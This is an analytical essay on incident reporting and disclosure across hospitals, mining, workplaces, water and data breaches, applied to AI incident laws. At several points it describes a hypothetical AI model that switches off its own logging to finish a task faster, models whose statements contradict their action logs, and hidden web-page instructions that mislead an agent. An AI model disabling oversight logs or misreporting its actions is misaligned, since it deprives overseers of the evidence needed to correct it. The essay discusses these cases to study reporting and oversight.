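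Undertreating an injury to improve the record is worse than relabelling it, since it could leave the worker without adequate care. The survey shows that pressure to do this is common, but it did not count how many injuries ended up below the recording threshold. To count them, researchers would have to compare the treatment employers logged with an independent assessment of what each injury needed.

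Removing the severity threshold may help less than expected. Pennsylvania required hospitals to report every harmful event, however minor, so they could not argue that an event was too minor to report. They reported only 3 of the 21 Pennsylvania events in HHS OIG's 2012 list. In the other states on the list, which generally required reports only of more serious or specific events, hospitals reported none of 14. Both samples are small, but they suggest that a lower threshold does little to increase reporting when staff do not recognise an event as reportable.

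There is less evidence that companies report too much. About 20% of the injury reports that Michigan employers sent to the compensation bureau were for injuries below the legal reporting threshold, usually an absence of more than seven days. Michigan employers were also leaving most long absences out of the federal survey, so a company can over-report to one office while under-reporting to another. In the 2018 hospital sample, hospitals reported 7 of the 79 recorded events that they had no duty to report, and they did so for learning purposes. Neither case looks like an attempt to overwhelm a regulator with reports.

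### Medical devices, including those that use AI

Some AI products are medical devices, so they already fall under a long-established reporting duty. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions within 30 days, according to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*. This duty is broader than most AI incident laws because it covers some malfunctions that have not yet hurt anyone.

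The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, collects the reports in a database called MAUDE. By August 2024 the FDA had authorised 950 devices that use AI or machine learning, but *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* says it is unclear how well MAUDE captures the problems particular to them. According to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, the standard coding scheme has 27 broad categories of device problem, one of which covers both ordinary programs and AI systems. A researcher who counts entries in that category therefore cannot separate AI errors, such as a misread scan, from ordinary software faults, such as a frozen screen.

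Researchers can use the dates in a database of medical-device incident reports to look for late filings, but they cannot tell from the reports alone whether a manufacturer withheld bad news or took months to connect a patient's injury with its product. Failures that nobody reported do not appear in the database. Until 2019, a summary-reporting programme also let some manufacturers file in a form that kept many reports out of public view, so outsiders could have assumed that a company had not reported when it had a lawful arrangement with the regulator.

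### What would measure under-reporting in AI

Public lists of AI incidents are a poor way to check whether companies report what the new laws require. Dixon and Frase (2024) explain in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that the two main general lists, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, depend on members of the public to send in media reports and classify harm differently. A researcher could try to estimate the number of unlisted incidents from the overlap between the two lists, a method called capture–recapture, but an incident that makes the news is likely to reach both lists, and one that stays inside a company will reach neither. The estimate would therefore cover incidents that journalists might report and miss those that a developer could easily hide.

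When harm happens in public, there are better records than the company's own reports. A driverless-car crash may leave a police report or an insurance claim, and a death in hospital leaves a chart. For deception inside a developer, the comparable evidence is the record of what the model did and what its engineers wrote about it at the time. Without access to that record, outsiders can do little to settle a dispute such as the one in 2026 over OpenAI's incident count.

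With access, they could copy the design of the hospital studies. Reviewers would need to narrow the search with warning signs, as the hospital reviewers did with readmissions, because reportable events are presumably rare. If one session in 100,000 contained such an event, a random sample of 780 sessions would contain none more than 99% of the time. The warning signs might include monitors that stopped running, permissions that changed without approval, and statements by a model that contradict the log of its actions.

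Two reviewers could then judge separately whether each event met the legal definition. Their rate of disagreement would also be useful, because "materially increased catastrophic risk" is vague. If experts with full access often disagree about whether an event qualifies, a developer's failure to report it is weak evidence of concealment, and the legislature should clarify the definition before it raises the fine.

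The reviewers would check whether each event they agreed on was in the company's own tracker, whether anyone had considered reporting it, and whether the state had received a report. An event missing from the tracker would suggest that monitoring was weak or that staff did not think the event worth recording. If the company had recorded an event but never considered reporting it, that would suggest that staff did not know the rule. If the company had considered reporting an event and decided against it for reasons that neither reviewer found plausible, concealment would become the more likely explanation. Confidential interviews with staff could help to identify events that people had noticed but were afraid to record.

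A model that can switch off its own log can destroy the evidence that reviewers need. Dixon and Frase recommend exploring automated collection of technical data about AI incidents, and the developer would have to keep those data where the model could not alter them. Reviewers would also need California's confidential filings. The Michigan study is a useful precedent because its researchers matched confidential federal records in a locked room at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and officials checked every analysis before it left the building.

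## Does publishing failures make companies safer?

A confidential report reaches only officials, who may do little with it. If the public can read about a failure, customers can leave, investors can sell their shares and workers can demand changes, so a company might have to improve even where the regulator is weak. But publicity also gives companies more reason to hide failures. In Denmark, the number of aviation reports halved after outsiders gained the right to read them. The strongest evidence that publicity improves safety comes from failures that government inspectors found, which companies could not keep secret by not reporting them.

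### Mine safety in company accounts

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a clause in a financial reform law, the Dodd-Frank Act. It required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, to list serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector found an imminent danger at a mine, most owners also had to announce it within four business days.

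The federal mine inspectorate had published the information in these disclosures online since 2000, but few people visited the site, and it was hard to work out which mines a company owned. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) could therefore measure the effect of wider publicity alone. They compared mines whose owners had to make the new disclosures with mines whose owners did not, from 2002 to 2013. After the law took effect, citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% at the disclosing mines relative to the others. Injuries that caused death, permanent disability or at least a week's absence fell by 13%.

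Minor citations, which owners did not have to disclose, fell as well. They would probably have risen if inspectors had started to treat serious violations as minor ones, knowing that investors would read about the serious ones. To test whether listed companies had reacted more strongly than private ones to the disaster itself, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 mining law that followed similar disasters and applied to every mine. They found that the two groups had responded alike.

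The improvement came with a 7.1% fall in output per hour worked at the disclosing coal mines, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. A company that was only making its safety record look better would have had no reason to mine more slowly, so the slowdown is some evidence that the mines did change how they worked.

Investors may have pressured companies to improve safety. Before the law, share prices barely moved in the five days after an inspector issued an imminent danger order. After the law, they fell by an average of 0.7%, although that figure is only weakly distinguishable from chance. Mutual funds, especially those that advertised socially responsible investment, sold shares in companies that had announced such orders. Executives also had to sign off on the safety record every quarter, which may have prompted some of them to read it.

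### Press releases about workplace violations

In 2009 OSHA, the federal workplace inspectorate, adopted a common rule for publicising violations. If an inspection led to penalties above $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, OSHA sent a press release to local newspapers and trade publications. One release, which the local paper covered the same day, described missing guardrails and unsafe wiring at a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, and suggested that the plant was not committed to protecting its workers.

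Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the penalty cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of being a bad employer. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that OSHA publicised only the first. Other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres of a publicised offender had 73% fewer violations, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, *Regulation by shaming* (2020). They also had fewer injuries.

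Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve as much as one press release. Johnson's 2017 draft put the number at 40 or more, so the exact figure is less certain than the finding that a press release achieves more than an inspection. Even at the lower figure, press releases would be an efficient tool for an agency that, together with its state counterparts, inspects fewer than 1% of workplaces a year.

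The press releases had no effect where unions were weak. Johnson measured union strength by the share of workers in unions in each county and by whether state law restricted unions' power, and got the same result both ways. Bad publicity seems to help workers who can already bargain for safer conditions. If employers had simply been afraid of inspectors, they should have responded even where unions were weak.

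Employers also had little chance to manipulate this system. OSHA's inspectors found the violations it published. OSHA told only its own staff about the cutoff, so a company did not know that getting its penalty reduced to $39,000 would keep it out of the newspapers.

### Drinking-water reports

American water suppliers have had to give their customers an annual report on contaminants and broken standards since the late 1990s. Those serving at least 10,000 people must mail it to every household. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. According to Bennear and Olmstead's own summary, mailing the reports reduced violations by the large suppliers by 30% to 44%, and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. These suppliers had previously broken a standard about once every two years.

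A later national study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023), found that violations fell by about 33% and stayed down for at least four years. Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that suppliers learned something from preparing the reports and changed how they operated. Bennear and Olmstead had earlier suspected that suppliers were worried about a political reaction, since households can hardly switch to another water company. The later results give reason to doubt this, because suppliers that had to mail the report did not reliably improve more than those that only had to publish it in a newspaper, and the response did not depend on customers' income, race or politics.

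If this explanation is right, a disclosure rule can produce learning even when hardly anyone reads the disclosures. However, the earlier summary had called the explanation unlikely, because suppliers already had to monitor their water and report violations to the state. The national estimate is also harder to interpret than the Massachusetts one. Every community supplier had to produce a report from the same year, so there was no group without disclosure to compare against. Congress was also spending about $1 billion a year on grants and cheap loans for water systems, so better pipes and treatment plants could explain part of the fall.

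Water suppliers test their own water, and some avoided violations by taking extra samples instead of improving the water. Under the federal rule on coliform bacteria, a supplier that took at least 40 samples in a month broke the standard if more than 5% were positive. Three positive samples out of 40 (7.5%) were a violation, but if the supplier took another 20 samples and all were clean, the share fell to exactly 5% and the supplier met the standard.

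*Sampling out* (Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead, 2009) examined monthly data from more than 500 Massachusetts water systems and found that those with the most to gain from extra samples were the most likely to take them. Without this practice, the state would have recorded a significant number of additional violations. Baker and colleagues could not test whether disclosure made the practice more common, because they would have needed paper records from more than 46,000 suppliers. Some of the improvement reported to customers may therefore have come from extra sampling rather than cleaner water.

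### Letters after a data breach

Between 2003 and 2018, every American state adopted a law requiring companies to notify people when their personal data was lost or stolen. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used the laws' different starting dates to estimate that they reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average between 2002 and 2009. In a 2008 draft, with fewer years of data, they had found no significant effect.

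The number of recorded breaches is a misleading measure of whether a notification law makes companies safer. Romanosky and colleagues point out that such a law brings hidden breaches into the statistics, so the number rises even if companies are becoming more careful. They used victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission instead. A count of AI incidents would have the same problem in its first years, and a legislature that saw the count rise might wrongly conclude that the reporting law had failed.

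A breach letter can reduce identity theft in two ways. The recipient can freeze their credit or close an account, and the company may improve its security to avoid sending more letters. Only the second makes the company safer, and there is little evidence that this happens. Researchers who counted breaches directly found no drop in their number after the laws passed, though their count has the weakness just described.

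Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, examined the provisions of these laws separately, using 20 years of data. The study compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states, chosen to match its earlier history. The basic duty to notify consumers reduced reports of identity theft by only 3% to 5%. A requirement to notify a state regulator as well reduced them by about 10%. Regulators can investigate a company and recover money for its customers, while notified consumers can usually only protect their own accounts.

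Laws that required notification letters even for low-risk data breaches increased reports of identity theft by about 5%, possibly because people who get too many warnings start to ignore even the serious ones. Some of the increase may also have come without any rise in theft, if the letters prompted people to check old accounts and discover thefts they would otherwise have missed. Under either explanation, a regulator that publishes every minor AI malfunction should not assume that more notices will make people safer.

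### How companies and professionals improve the published number

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates from heart bypass surgery for each hospital and surgeon. They adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon examining a patient can see risks that the adjustment misses. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that surgeons and hospitals began to select healthier patients. The report cards also helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but overall they led to higher spending and worse health, particularly for the sickest patients.

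The surgeons lowered their death rates by choosing whom to treat, without having to falsify anything. An AI developer can do something similar by publishing only the safety tests it selects.

Under the Toxics Release Inventory, large American polluters must report how much of each listed chemical they release to the EPA, which publishes the figures. Earlier research reviewed by Romanosky and colleagues suggested that publication reduced pollution through its effect on share prices. Companies lost an average of 0.3% of their share value on the day of the first disclosure, and those whose shares fell furthest later reduced their emissions most.

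But *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the inventory with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show declines to match large reported reductions. Factories may estimate many of their releases, so a new method of calculation can lower the reported figures without any change in pollution. Monitors also pick up chemicals from cars and other factories, so a mismatch does not prove that any one company misreported. Still, a fall in the published figures is weak evidence of cleaner air until somebody has checked it.

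Some companies instead publish more than the rules require. In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule that requires listed companies to announce a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In several early announcements, companies reported attacks they had not judged material. A company that announces too much is hard to accuse of concealment, but investors then have to work out which attacks matter. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC's corporation finance division, asked companies to use a separate heading for attacks they had not judged material. A year later, American banking associations petitioned the SEC to withdraw the requirement, arguing among other things that criminals were using the threat of disclosure to extort their victims.

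### What companies tell investors about AI

Listed companies in the United States must also describe their material risks in their annual reports. In 2023, 12% of companies in the S&P 500 share index named AI as one of these risks, and by 2025, 72% did. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether these warnings covered the harms AI later caused.

Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. A language model sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, such as privacy violations or security weaknesses. On a sample of 100 incidents, its labels agreed closely with a human coder's. For 1,901 incidents, the company had made a suitable filing both before and after the incident. The researchers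 checked whether each of these filings mentioned the incident's type of risk. They also counted the risk as disclosed afterwards if the company announced the incident.

| | Disclosed after the incident | Not disclosed after the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed before the incident | 845 (44.5%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Not disclosed before the incident | 99 (5.2%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Two Alphabet incidents from November 2024 show how incidents are matched to the risks disclosed in company filings. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of harm Alphabet had already warned of in its filings. Changes to Google's search engine also cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet did not mention a matching risk in any filing before or after.

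Companies rarely changed what they told investors after an incident. In the 845 cases where the company had already disclosed the risk, it left the warning unchanged in 45% and reworded it without adding anything about that risk in 44%. In 8% it said more about the type of risk. The new text referred to the particular technology, product or harm in only 23 cases, as when Tesla mentioned its Full Self-Driving feature by name after a fatal crash. Companies reported the event themselves in 33 of all 1,901 incidents.

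Counting even half of the incidents as disclosed is generous. Almost half of the valid matches between a warning and an incident rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. When Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year, 54% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, still matched an earlier warning, compared with 62% in the real data. Much of the apparent foresight therefore came from companies with long lists of risks.

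The same test makes the omissions look more deliberate, or at least more systematic. Filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and the concentration of power. That 2% is far lower than chance matches would have produced. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies tell investors about a harm when somebody can make the company pay for it. People can sue over a violation of their privacy, but rarely over damage to public debate.

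The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies may understand their risks better, or they may only be issuing broader warnings, as happened in cybersecurity. Companies' warnings about cyber risk used to be associated with later breaches, but the association weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to include such warnings regardless of their exposure. A broad warning usually protects a company from the complaint that it hid a risk, but not always. In 2019, Facebook paid $100 million to settle the SEC's charge that it had misled investors by presenting the misuse of user data as a possibility when it had already happened.

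The study measures what companies wrote, so it cannot establish whether disclosure made their AI safer. Where companies changed their systems, Allmendinger and colleagues trace the change to courts, regulators or the press. Meta, for example, shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. The study also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

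### When publication is likely to help

Publication works best when the company does not control the measurement. Inspectors found the violations at the mines and workplaces, whereas water suppliers chose how many samples to take and surgeons chose their patients. Nursing homes report their own falls, and the homes with the lowest published rates had left out the most falls. If California published each AI developer's incident count, the figures would embarrass the developer that monitored its models most closely.

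A 2019 study by Raji and Buolamwini, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that AI companies narrowed the error gaps in their systems after an independent audit named them and published their results. Because the auditors chose the test, a company could improve its published result only by changing its system, although the system might still have improved more on the test than in ordinary use.

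Somebody must also be able to act on the information. Unionised workers could use a press release, and investors could sell mining shares. Customers are unlikely to punish a developer for dangers that fall mainly on outsiders, so publicity about catastrophic risk may have to work through regulators, insurers or the developer's own engineers. Few of these engineers have a union, but rivals are eager to hire the best ones, and losing them would matter to the developer.

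Readers need comparable figures too. Water suppliers all face the same limits on the same contaminants, but frontier developers sell different products to very different numbers of people. A developer with ten times the users could have ten times the incidents and still be safer. Dividing incidents by sessions would help only if the sessions were equally risky, but a model that runs a company's servers can do far more damage than one that drafts emails.

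SB 53 avoids most of these distortions because it makes very little public. California's annual summary is anonymised, so nobody can use it to compare developers or put pressure on a particular one. The state could keep companies' incident reports confidential and still publish the failures that outside testers or investigators had confirmed, naming the developer and giving the date it fixed each one. Developers could not avoid being named by declining to report.

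## Do reports lead to learning, or does fear of lawsuits prevent it?

A company can report all its failures, even publicly, and still repeat them. To learn from a report, the company has to find out why the failure happened, change something to make it less likely, and check later that the change worked. Fear of lawsuits can stop this work, because a candid explanation of a failure is useful to anyone suing the company, but organisations also fail to learn when nobody is suing them.

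### From report to repair

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) describes an airline that had two accidents within a year. In the first, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the second, mechanics who had been checking a warning light forgot to put the covers back on the engines, which lost their oil in flight. When the airline examined the accidents together, it found that the pilot and the mechanics had all been hurrying because the company put so much weight on leaving on time. If it had instead blamed each accident on the people involved and fired the pilot, the next pilot would have been under the same pressure.

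Hospitals in many countries now investigate incidents using "root cause analysis", a method borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2016) argue in *The problem with root cause analysis* that the name encourages investigators to look for a single cause, when most serious incidents have several.

Even a good remedy may not reach everyone who needs it. British Airways recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector in 1995. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators discovered that Air France had never made the changes.

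Testing a remedy directly is better than watching whether reports of the failure stop. Watching reports is easier, but they may stop because staff have got used to the problem or are tired of reporting it. If the hypothetical San Francisco developer rebuilt the log that its model had switched off, engineers could give the model another task that it would finish sooner without the log and see whether it switched the log off again.

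### Do airlines and rocket builders learn from accidents?

Haunschild and Sullivan tested whether airlines learn more from accidents with several kinds of cause than from simple ones. They collected 1,346 accidents and lesser incidents at 310 American airlines between 1983 and 1997, and sorted the causes in the official investigation reports into 23 categories. They measured the variety of causes with the formula

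H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An accident with one cause scores 0, and one with four causes of four different kinds scores 1.39.

Haunschild and Sullivan then compared each airline's score over the previous three years with its current rate of accidents and incidents, allowing for its size, age, profits and number of recent events. The average rate was 4.07 per 100,000 departures. Airlines whose individual events had causes one standard deviation more varied had 0.88 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. When they measured variety across all of an airline's events together, the difference was 1.66. Airlines learned much less from the number of accidents alone, since each additional recent event went with a fall of only about 0.04.

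Airlines whose earlier incidents had more varied causes also had fewer pilot errors later, which fits the idea that variety pushes investigators to look beyond blaming the pilot. But variety mainly helped airlines that flew few types of aircraft. Airlines with mixed fleets seemed to learn more from the rest of the industry.

*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010), the best-known study of rocket launches, reports a stronger effect. It covers more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004. Organisations that had suffered failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. After a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. Those percentages come from the statistical model's term for how quickly the benefit of experience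 fades, not from tests of what engineers remembered.

### A method that finds learning in random numbers

Part of this apparent learning may be a statistical illusion. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, simulated 1,000 attempts at a task, each with the same 1% chance of failure, so that no learning could occur. They then applied a common method in this field, which predicts each result from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. Each earlier failure appeared to cut the chance of another by about three percentage points.

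The attempts made after exactly two failures show why. They are a run of successes ending in the third failure, because every later attempt has at least three failures behind it, so the failure comes when the count of successes is highest. The same is true of every other group except possibly the last, which may contain no failure. In the calculation, risk therefore appears to rise with each success and drop after each failure, even when it never changed.

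Bennett and Snyder also tried the method on American liver transplants, counting a patient's death within a day as a failure. It suggested strong learning, but only about half as much as it had for randomly generated deaths. They then used a more reliable method, testing whether a death affected the next few operations at the same hospital, and found little evidence of learning. If anything, a death made another more likely in the next operation. A hospital may need months to change its practice, though, so a test covering at most ten operations could miss slower improvement.

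Bennett and Snyder list both the rocket and the airline studies among those with similar methods, but do not claim to have refuted either. The rocket study is more exposed to the problem because it used running totals of successes and failures. The airline study, by Haunschild and Sullivan, counted only the previous three years, which is close to the correction that Bennett and Snyder recommend, and its main result concerns the variety of causes. The airline result is therefore moderately good evidence of learning, but the rocket percentages are hard to rely on.

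Researchers who study organisations from the inside tend to find less learning. Bennett and Snyder quote one of them, Edmondson, who asked executives what share of their organisations' failures were truly somebody's fault. The executives usually said 2% to 5%, but admitted that their organisations treated 70% to 90% as somebody's fault.

### When near misses teach and when they reassure

In 2002 a piece of insulation broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to investigate. Early in 2003 insulation also broke off during the launch of Columbia, and the shuttle was destroyed and its seven crew members died. The investigation that followed recommended 29 changes. *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) reports Desai's view that the responses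 differed because NASA regarded the Atlantis flight as a success.

Commercial airlines do better than this, but only with dangers they already know. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines. They improved after near misses only if these belonged to a recognised category that they knew had caused accidents before, according to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*.

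Madsen and colleagues call Southwest Flight 1455 a clear example of normalisation of deviance. In March 2000, its pilots made a steep, fast approach that had worked before to a short runway in Burbank, California. The plane crashed through a metal fence at the end of the runway and stopped near a petrol station.

A count of near misses can be just as hard to interpret. Aircraft on the ground at Atlanta's airport came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times in one month, but none collided. Madsen and colleagues ask whether such a record means that an airport is heading for a collision or that its staff are skilled at handling aircraft close together.

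Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer after them. But in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened.

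An AI developer could easily apply this finding when writing incident reports. The invented San Francisco company could describe its incident as "logging interrupted for nine days, no customer impact" or as "for nine days we could not have seen what the model was doing." Engineers are more likely to act on the second. Near misses will still be easy to dismiss when no similar disaster is known to have happened, and frontier AI has many such near misses.

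### Why millions of hospital reports taught so little

By the mid-2010s, staff in Britain's National Health Service had filed well over a million incident reports with a national system. About a fifth concerned patient falls, and most of these added little to what everyone already knew. Staff were asked to report any unintended event that harmed or could have harmed a patient, so they had no guidance on which hazards most needed attention.

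The health service had copied aviation's forms and databases but not its investigators. At many airlines, a safety team independent of line managers follows up reports and answers to the board, and a national agency investigates the worst accidents. In hospitals, reports often went to the reporter's own boss, who might have contributed to the problem, and under many reporting systems staff heard little about what happened next. Some staff fixed problems on the spot without reporting them, which helped only the patient they were treating.

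*Opportunities for incident reporting*, a letter from researchers who had analysed more than 50,000 reports from primary care, replies that such collections can yield lessons if analysed carefully. This is probably true, especially if AI reads the text, but somebody must still change the drug label or the staffing rota, and an analyst in a national office usually has no power to do either.

Fear of lawsuits cannot be the main reason the reports didn't lead to learning, because staff did file them. Immunity from lawsuits would have brought in more reports, but it would not have provided anyone to investigate them.

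### Why lawyers run investigations of cyberattacks

In American lawsuits, each side can demand the other's internal documents. Legal privilege exempts confidential communications with lawyers about legal advice, and a related rule exempts work prepared for litigation. So after a cyberattack, a company's lawyers often hire the outside security experts themselves, which lets the company argue that the findings are part of its legal defence.

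For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed lawyers, security experts and others who respond to cyberattacks. They found that lawyers lead the response mainly because companies expect them to keep the findings confidential. They write that courts deciding whether a security firm's report is privileged may consider who hired, supervised and paid the firm, what the report says, and who has seen it. A report that recommends repairs and circulates among engineers may lose its protection because it looks like ordinary business. Lawyers therefore often tell investigators to leave out recommendations, restrict who sees the findings, or write no report.

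Legal privilege has a reasonable defence, because without it some companies would avoid investigating, as the earlier economic models of self-auditing predict. But a company that wants the strongest protection has to keep the findings from many of the people who could use them. It is impossible to tell from interviews how many later attacks a fuller report would have prevented, and the study covers cyberattacks, not AI failures.

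The same incentives would apply to an AI developer facing a lawsuit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report with many contributors from the insurance industry, warns that companies bury findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It proposes that insurers encourage or require a structured investigation before settling a major claim. The investigator would reconstruct what an AI agent received, what it produced and which other software it used, then look for causes in the system's design, the conditions it encountered and its reasoning. The investigator would also examine the company's decisions, such as whether managers ignored warnings from pre-release tests.

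Even a thorough investigator may find that some evidence is gone. If hidden instructions on a web page misled the agent, for example, the page's owner may since have changed it. Insurers also have mixed incentives. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that an insurer trying to limit its liability can find lawyers more attractive than safety engineers, and an insurer paying for the company's defence has little reason to give the other side a frank report.

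### The Uber conviction

Legal privilege does not cover a scheme to hide a crime from investigators. In 2016 hackers stole the personal details of 57 million Uber customers and 600,000 drivers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was already investigating the company. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, treated the theft as a "bug bounty" case, in which a company rewards people for reporting security flaws, and had the hackers sign nondisclosure agreements.

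A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and of misprision, or concealing a known felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation in 2023. Judge McKeown's opinion in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025) upheld the conviction, and Sullivan took the case to the Supreme Court in March 2026.

The conviction matters for reporting because a prosecution threatens an executive personally, whereas fines under the AI laws fall on the company. But in that case prosecutors could point to a federal investigation already under way and a crime by the hackers. There might well be neither if a developer privately decides that SB 53 doesn't cover its model's deception. The case also gives security officers a reason to call in lawyers sooner, which could lead companies to report more breaches but record less about their causes.

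### Protecting investigations from the courts

Some American laws keep the analysis of a failure out of court while leaving the victims free to sue. After an air crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works out the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot punish anyone. A federal statute bars the use of the Board's report in lawsuits for damages, but the Board's rules let the parties use its investigators' factual reports. A bereaved family can therefore rely on those reports for facts about the wreckage or the crew, but needs its own experts to argue that the airline was negligent. The FAA separately protects pilots who report their own mistakes.

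The Board publishes the kind of explanation that lawyers discourage after cyberattacks. Haunschild and Sullivan could code the causes of 1,346 events only because the Board's reports described them. But the Board also has the legal power to investigate without an airline's consent, so it is hard to say how much the rule about lawsuits contributes to these explanations. The rule's effect on safety is also hard to measure, because flying has become safer for many other reasons, such as better aircraft, and there is no comparable group of American airlines without the rule.

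The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gave hospitals a different protection. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a federally listed patient safety organisation, which studies such reports from many hospitals. The analysis is then privileged, although the patient's medical records are not. The federal rules implementing the Act took effect in 2009. The chart reviews described earlier found that hospitals recorded a larger share of harm events in 2018 than in 2008. The Act may have contributed to that improvement, but comparing the two samples cannot separate its effect from that of other changes hospitals made.

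The main objection is that these protections can deprive victims of the best evidence of what went wrong. An injured patient may know only that an operation ended badly, while the hospital has a document explaining why. In 2004, Florida's voters gave patients a constitutional right to see hospital records about adverse incidents. The state's supreme court held in 2017 that hospitals could not use the federal Act to withhold incident reports that state law required.

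Defenders of the privilege reply that hospitals would not write such candid analyses without it, so patients lose little they would otherwise have had. Patients can also still get the original records. This argument is fairly strong for a hospital chart or a crashed aircraft, because an outside expert can examine the same evidence as the official investigator. It is weaker for AI, because the only detailed record of what a model did may be on the developer's servers, and the developer may decide how long to keep it. A law that protected a developer's analysis would also have to make the developer preserve the raw logs and disclose them to people the model had harmed.

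Lawsuits can produce knowledge as well as suppress it. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from American malpractice claims. This data existed because patients had been able to sue, and the project used it to improve medical practice, which helped to sharply reduce deaths.

### What companies said after AI incidents

Since 2023, the editors of the AI Incident Database have marked official responses from the companies involved, hoping that developers would explain what went wrong. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025. The editors had marked a response in 48 of them, but Richards and colleagues found that 97% of these responses did not meet the database's own definition. Many came from victims, parents or legislators. Others were company remarks to journalists, often blaming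 somebody else. For example, after an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust it.

Only five were official statements volunteered by a company. Microsoft published a blog post after users got its chatbot Tay to produce racist messages, and a security company released a "field incident report" after its robot hit a toddler in a shopping centre. Google admitted that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical images. The companies said they intended to learn, but according to Richards and colleagues they did not say what they were learning or would do differently.

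Organisations were no more likely to respond when it was clear who was responsible. The same organisation had both built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a marked response. Who was harmed may have mattered more. After Tay, Microsoft promised to improve the technology, but in a later case with an organisation as the victim, Microsoft opened a formal investigation within a month. Two cases are weak evidence for this. The database also relies on news stories in English, so these percentages don't describe AI incidents in general.

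A company may also learn privately and say nothing, especially if its lawyers expect a lawsuit. Microsoft's engineers could have made many changes after Tay without describing them in a blog post. The public statements are therefore poor evidence of what the companies learned, and they gave other developers little help in avoiding the same mistake.

Richards and colleagues contrast these statements with the response when a driverless car first killed a pedestrian. Public agencies investigated the crash and published detailed reports. A later study used those reports to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones as well as faults in the technology.

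## Do safety cases improve safety? The record in oil, aviation and buildings

A safety case is meant to reveal a fault before it causes an incident that a company would have to report. British regulators have required safety cases for decades in industries such as nuclear power, offshore oil and rail, so there is a long record to examine. In 2006, a fire on a military aircraft killed everyone on board, a year after the aircraft's owner and manufacturer had finished a safety case for it.

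### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with the overall claim that the system is safe enough. The writer then splits this into smaller claims, usually one for each hazard, as Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues describe. For each hazard, the writer explains what would count as dealing with it adequately and then cites the evidence. A reader can therefore see what each test result or certificate is supposed to prove.

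Suppose the owner of a 12-storey block of flats claims that a fire in one flat is very unlikely to kill anybody in another. A short version of the safety case might look like this.

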